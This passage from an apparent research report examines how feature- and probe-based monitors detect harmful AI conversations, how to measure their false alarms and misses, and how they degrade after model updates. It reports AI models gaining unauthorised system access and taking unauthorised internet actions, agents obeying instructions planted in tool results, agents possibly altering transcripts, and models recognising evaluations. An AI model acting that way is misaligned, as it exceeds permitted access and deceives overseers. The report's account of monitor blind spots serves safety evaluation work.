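When a probe flags a conversation, it gives the reviewer only a score. A developer could then compute the full dictionary for that conversation and list the labels of the features that fired most strongly where the score peaked. If 5.5% of traffic reaches this step, running the million-feature dictionary from the earlier example takes less than 3% of the compute needed to run the 8-billion-parameter reviewer on all traffic.

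If a probe for biological weapons raises an alarm while features labeled as academic formatting are strongly active, the reviewer would have reason to suspect an accidental pattern in the probe's training data, like the one Bricken and colleagues found. When a request is openly harmful, a language model can probably explain the problem just as well from the text, without feature labels. Labels, or the written descriptions of activations that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed, could add more when the text looks harmless.

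After an incident, investigators often need to know why a model acted as it did. In *Interpreting Harm Pressure in Multiple-Choice Question Settings* (2025), Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic used features to explain a small example of this kind. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions, but its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, when they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer.

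The researchers traced the errors to the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token. Features for detecting harm interacted with a refusal feature and made the model attend less to the correct answer. When the researchers turned down the refusal feature, most of the errors disappeared and accuracy rose to 93%. This is stronger evidence of the cause than a label that merely fits the behaviour. But they had chosen a simple behaviour that is easy to trigger and measure, whereas a real incident may involve thousands of decisions.

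Anthropic's interpretability team now puts considerable effort into investigating real incidents. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside cybersecurity evaluations, and Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by AISI. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these events to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Lindsey notes that such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. The model's written explanation may not be enough to establish, for example, whether its reasoning was motivated.

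Investigators of the Hugging Face incident had to rely mainly on text. Henry found no mention of activations or interpretability in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page one. METR couldn't run the main model involved, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. OpenAI has since given outsiders a larger role in its assessments, signing agreements with Goodfire and three other independent assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that this falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised.

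An investigator with the model's weights and an accurate transcript can recompute the activations later. If an agent has altered the transcript, the recomputed activations will reflect the altered version. Henry points out that developers can't keep everything a model computes, but they could save the values of a few hundred chosen features while the agent works. If the agent couldn't access that record, investigators could compare it with the recomputed values to find where someone had changed the transcript.

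## What would show that a monitor catches real problems

Suppose 100 of a developer's next million conversations are harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It would catch 90 harmful conversations and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, it could raise only about 90 false ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.009%. For comparison, Anthropic's production system for weapons requests refuses 0.05% of traffic, which would be 500 conversations in a million.

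It takes many harmless conversations to check a rate this low. A monitor with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ has a chance of $(1-\alpha)^m$ of raising no false alarm on $m$ independent harmless conversations. To be 95% confident that the rate is no higher than $\alpha$, a developer needs a test with no false alarms on at least

$$m = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln (1-\alpha)}$$

conversations. That is 59 conversations for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 33,300 for 0.009%. A benchmark with 1,000 harmless prompts therefore can't show that a monitor is good enough for this traffic, however well the monitor does on it.

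### Why a high AUROC can hide a useless alarm

AUROC, which many studies report, is a poor measure of how a monitor performs at low false-alarm rates, because it averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless conversations. Suppose two monitors each score a million conversations, 100 of them harmful. Monitor A scores 1% of the harmless conversations above every harmful one and the rest below every harmful one. Its AUROC is 0.99, yet it would raise about 10,000 false alarms before its first correct one. Monitor B scores 60 of the harmful conversations above every harmless one and can't tell the other 40 from harmless ones. Its AUROC is 0.80, but it could catch 60 harmful conversations with no false alarms.

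Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, found a similar gap in an experiment with an AI agent. The agent read tool results that contained planted instructions, and probes on its activations predicted whether it would carry them out. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed when its threshold was meant to keep false alarms to 5%. Two other monitors, with thresholds meant to keep false alarms to 10%, raised false alarms in 19% and 20% of the test cases. The test was small, two cases short of the minimum Gao had set beforehand. Elsewhere in the study, adding activations to a text classifier raised the share of high-stakes prompts caught from 38% to 64%, at a threshold set for 5% false alarms.

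The developer also has to decide what counts as one case. Gao's agent made ten attempts at each task. If a monitor wrongly flags 5% of harmless attempts, and its errors are independent, it has a 40% chance of flagging at least one of ten harmless attempts. To keep false alarms to 0.009% of sessions, a monitor that checks an agent 100 times per session would need a false alarm rate of about 0.00009% per check.

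### Comparing monitors with the model's own refusals

A monitor can do well even at a strict threshold by catching requests that the model would have refused anyway. In *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) therefore treated each model's refusals as a detector and tested whether monitors that read activations could beat it. They compared 38 such monitors, none of which used labelled features, on 15 open models of up to 32 billion parameters. The monitors included linear probes, small neural networks and Latent Guard, which checks whether a prompt's activations are closer to the average for harmful prompts or for harmless ones.

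The main test set had 2,248 prompts whose wording was misleading about whether they were harmful. Harmful requests contained slang or misspellings, or came with a persuasive justification or a jailbreak. Harmless requests came with the same kind of jailbreak or contained an alarming word. For example, one user requested synonyms of "happy" to "murder" in an essay. The median model refused 32% of the harmful prompts and 4.5% of the harmless ones. The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged exactly as many harmless prompts as the model had refused. The table gives medians over the 15 models.

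| Detector | What it reads | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| The model's refusals | Its own reply | 32% |
| Latent Guard | Activations at the end of the request | 23% |
| Linear probe | Activations at the end of the request | 31% |
| Small neural network | Activations at the end of the request | 36% |
| Word-count classifier | Text | 24% |
| Small neural network | Text, as sentence embeddings | 35% |
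| Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier | Text | 40% |
| Latent Guard | Activations just before the reply | 44% |

At the end of the request, the probes did about as well as text classifiers trained on the same examples, except on harmful requests with a persuasive justification. On those, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class had an AUROC 0.11 higher than the comparable text classifier, and it did better in all 15 models.

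Latent Guard caught the most when it read the activations just before the reply, but by then the model has largely settled whether to refuse. To find out whether a monitor was tracking the harm or the model's decision, the researchers used prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed. On these prompts, let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which A's monitor separates the prompts that A refused from those that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. They computed

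$$\Pi = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

If both monitors respond only to the prompt, they rank the prompts in the same order, so a value of 0.7 for A means 0.3 for B, and $\Pi$ is zero. If each monitor responds to its own model and both values are 0.7, $\Pi$ is 0.4.

On the reworded prompts, monitors that read the end of the request had values between 0.05 and 0.15, while Latent Guard had a value of 0.42 when reading the position just before the reply. Every monitor that clearly did better than the refusals had a value of at least 0.25. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the monitors that work better are an early copy of the model's decision, so they can't independently check that decision. They tested only fairly simple monitors that read one token, so the result may not hold for monitors that combine many tokens.

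### Measuring what a monitor adds

The difference between a monitor and the refusals has two parts. If the model refuses a share $r$ of harmful prompts, and the monitor catches a share $h_{\text{ref}}$ of those it refused and $h_{\text{ans}}$ of those it answered, then

$$\text{gain} = (1-r)\,h_{\text{ans}} - r\,(1-h_{\text{ref}})$$

With Latent Guard's median values just before the reply, this is 0.68 × 0.18 − 0.32 × 0.06, or about 0.10. The median gain across individual models was slightly lower, at 0.07.

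This formula treats the monitor as a replacement for refusals. A developer who adds a monitor keeps the refusals, so the second term drops out. That leaves $h_{\text{ans}}$ and the false alarms on harmless prompts that the model would have answered. Even the 18% is probably too generous, because the researchers counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. They audited 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule counted as answers, and only 13 gave harmful help.

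*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) measures $h_{\text{ans}}$ at a false-alarm rate of 1%, with thresholds set on 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats. Karne worded each of 647 harmful requests in three ways, from indirect to blunt. Gemma-4-31B answered 340 of the indirect versions but only 12 of the blunt ones. On the indirect versions, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.91 and caught 67% of the requests that Gemma refused, but only 21% of those it answered. The best text classifier caught 63% of the refused requests and 55% of the answered ones.

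Karne tested pairs of monitors that raised an alarm whenever either monitor did. With the overall false-alarm rate held at 1%, no pair was better than the best single monitor. Further training on harmful and harmless requests in all three wordings helped much more, raising the share of answered requests that one text classifier caught from 24% to 89%.

Labelled features could have the same weakness. Most requests that models refuse are harmful, so a feature that tracks whether the model is about to refuse could easily get the label "harmful requests". It would do well on an ordinary benchmark but would not activate when the model complied with a harmful request, much as Weng and colleagues' features for sexual exploitation weakened in Hindi.

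The natural baseline for a feature alarm that detects model misconduct is the language model that already reviews the transcripts. Suppose this reviewer catches 80 of 100 incidents. If the alarm catches 70 incidents, all among those 80, it adds no detections. If it catches 15, including 10 that the reviewer missed, it reduces the number of missed incidents from 20 to 10.

### What model organisms can and cannot show

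Researchers often test detectors on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Because they know what the fault is, they can tell when a detector misses it. But a fault added deliberately may be easier to find than one that develops during ordinary training.

*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested how much detection depends on how a fault was trained in. The researchers trained three harmless faults into two models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing up submarines in military discussions. Using seven training methods, they built 61 faulty versions, or model organisms. Some learned from example conversations, some from documents that contained the fault indirectly, and some from pairs of answers with the better one marked.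 In the most realistic method, the researchers mixed pairs that taught the fault into one of the model's original training stages instead of adding a new stage at the end. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same fault showed it about equally often.

Several interpretability tools then searched for the fault, mostly using prompts unrelated to it. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Using its answers, another language model identified the fault 41% of the time on average. The rate fell to 16% for models that had learned the fault by imitating an organism's answers, and to 11% for models trained with the most realistic method. The ranking of the training methods changed with the fault, the model and the tool. Mixing unrelated data into training, which should make an organism more realistic, made the fault easier to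 find in some cases and harder in others.

The team also tested labelled features on 12 of the organisms built from Gemma 3 1B. For each organism, they took up to 150 features whose values had risen most compared with the original model, and had a language model judge which of their Neuronpedia labels related to the fault. On unrelated prompts, the share of relevant labels exceeded the team's estimate of the noise in only one organism, and only slightly (6.2% against 5.7%). On prompts about military topics, it exceeded the noise estimate in all five organisms with the submarine fault. On prompts about food, it did so in only one of the seven organisms with the Italian-food fault, and on only one of two measures.

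Labels therefore helped mainly with one fault, and only when the prompts were already about the right subject. This is a weak result for finding unknown faults, though it comes from a single dictionary of 16,384 features for a small model, and Szablewski and colleagues estimated each noise level from only seven comparisons.

If a monitor detects the fault in a model organism (a model deliberately trained to have a known fault), it can detect at least one version of that fault. If it misses the fault, the developer has found a blind spot. Neither result measures how well the monitor detects faults that arise naturally, because the trained faults are not a random sample of those. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing the monitor on several versions of the organism that were trained in different ways but show the fault equally often.

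*How to train your model organism* (2026) adds that a model organism should keep its general abilities and that its text and activations should look natural on ordinary prompts. Otherwise a monitor might detect side effects of the training instead of the fault. Four of the earlier projects it reviews, including *The Model Organism Lottery*, measured how often the fault appeared, but none fully measured whether the activations still looked natural.

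### A test for monitors built from labels

A test of a label-based monitor should show whether the alarm works on real cases and whether it works because of the labels. Before anyone looks at the test data, the developer should write down the harm, the search terms, the labels and features that the search returns, the rule for combining them, the threshold, and what counts as one case. Otherwise, the developer can easily try fifty features and report the one that happened to do best. Gao fixed all such choices for probes in advance and used the final test set for the agent only once. The monitor in *GateWatch* (2026) would be easy to specify this way because its whole decision rule is a logical combination of readable features.

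The test cases must differ in content from the cases used during development. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), some content appeared in both the training and test examples for one set of probes. The paper notes that those results don't measure how well the probes handle new content.

The developer should then compare the monitor with several alternatives at the same false-alarm rate:

- **Random features.** Draw the same number of features from the same dictionary, choosing ones that fire about as often, and repeat this many times. If the random sets do as well, the labels contributed nothing.
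- **Text alone.** Search the conversations for the words used to search the labels, and train a simple classifier on word counts if marked examples exist. If these do as well, there was no need to read activations.
- **A small probe.** Train it on whatever incidents the developer has. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) suggests that even a few may be enough, which would weaken the main argument for labelled features.

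A monitor's false alarm rate should be measured on real traffic, because models can treat tests differently. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* found signs in written descriptions of Claude's activations that Claude knew it was being evaluated. These signs appeared for 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but for less than 1% of real chats from users who had agreed to share their data.

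A developer who wants to monitor agents can't rely on tests with chat questions. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) studied agents that operate a phone. The researchers used plain questions and answers to find neurons that respond to harm. These neurons responded far less when the agent carried out a harmful task than when it judged whether the same task was harmful.

To measure sensitivity, the developer can replay recorded incidents through the monitor, as OpenAI does, leaving out any that helped to choose the features. Someone also has to decide which other conversations are harmful. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) uses a language model to mark harmful and harmless passages, and excludes any passage the model leaves unmarked from the evaluation. If the unmarked passages are the difficult ones, the results will look too good. People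 should check a sample of both marked and unmarked passages without knowing which ones raised an alarm. The developer also needs to test separately for deliberate attempts to evade the monitor, by users or by the model itself.

### Estimating what the monitor missed

Recorded incidents leave out harm that nobody noticed. To find it, the developer has to review conversations that raised no alarm, but a simple random sample will probably miss it when harm is rare. If 10 of 990,000 such conversations are harmful, a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none of them. Finding none would still be consistent with almost 3,000 harmful conversations among the 990,000.

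Reviewers can work more efficiently by checking a larger share of the conversations where misses are likely, then scaling up the results. If they check one in five conversations in a group, each harmful one they find counts as five. The table gives an invented example.

| Conversations without an alarm | Number | Reviewed | Harmful ones found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by a different monitor | 5,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
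| Score just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| All others | 965,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

If reviewers also confirm that 90 of the alarms were correct, the estimated sensitivity is 90 out of 120, or 75%. The last row makes this estimate uncertain, because finding no harmful conversations among the 2,000 reviewed is consistent with up to about 1,450 among the 965,000. To lower that limit to 10, the developer would have to review about 290,000 conversations and find no harmful ones.

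A language model could read 290,000 conversations for about $580, at 2,000 tokens per conversation and $1 per million tokens. But an estimate based on its reviews would leave out any harm the model can't recognise. Different monitors often miss the same cases. In Karne's study, 15 of 21 pairs did so more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated. The problem is worst for harm that leaves no sign in the text, where features might have their greatest advantage. Developers can find out how much the model misses by adding known cases to the conversations it reads, although those cases may be easier to recognise than ones nobody has found.

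### Testing again after each update

The results apply only to the version of the model that the developer tested. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models to detect four things, including harmful requests and personal data, then updated the models in up to twelve ways without changing the probes. Storing a model's numbers less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the method. Further training did so in 43% to 54% of cases.

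A developer who checked only the AUROC could miss the damage. For the probes that detect harmful requests, the median fall in AUROC across all updates was only 0.024, but the median fall in sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate was 10 percentage points. False alarms can also rise. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, the share of alarming but harmless prompts that the probes flagged rose from 29–42% to 38–68% when researchers applied them to distilled versions of the models, which had learned from another model's output.

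The repair may take little work. Duan fixed all 111 damaged cases in the repair test by adjusting the updated model's activations to match the original ones, without using marked examples. The same adjustment might let a developer keep an old dictionary and its labels, but Duan tested it only on probes.

### Which parts existing studies have met

Researchers have carried out most parts of this test, but usually on probes or for a different purpose.

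| Part of the test | Closest existing work | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fixed in advance | Gao | The monitors were probes, without labels |
| Random features | Vetter and colleagues | They tested whether features cause misalignment, not whether they detect it |
| Text-only baselines | Shone and Dunlap | They chose neurons using example passages and effects on output as well as labels |
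| Real traffic | Rakuten's filter for personal data | Marked examples determined which features mattered |
| Recorded incidents | OpenAI | Its monitors are not known to use labelled features |
| Cases without an alarm | Turner, Jermyn and Batson | They measured feature sensitivity on ordinary text, not on harmful conversations |
| Repeats after updates | Duan | The monitors were probes |

Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Mythos Preview's training met several of these conditions, but the company published case studies instead of false-alarm and miss rates.

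No published study appears to have run the whole test on a monitor whose features were chosen by their labels. Outside researchers could do much of it now on open models, using public collections of real chats like the one Karne used. Tests on a company's own incidents and unflagged traffic need the developer's cooperation.
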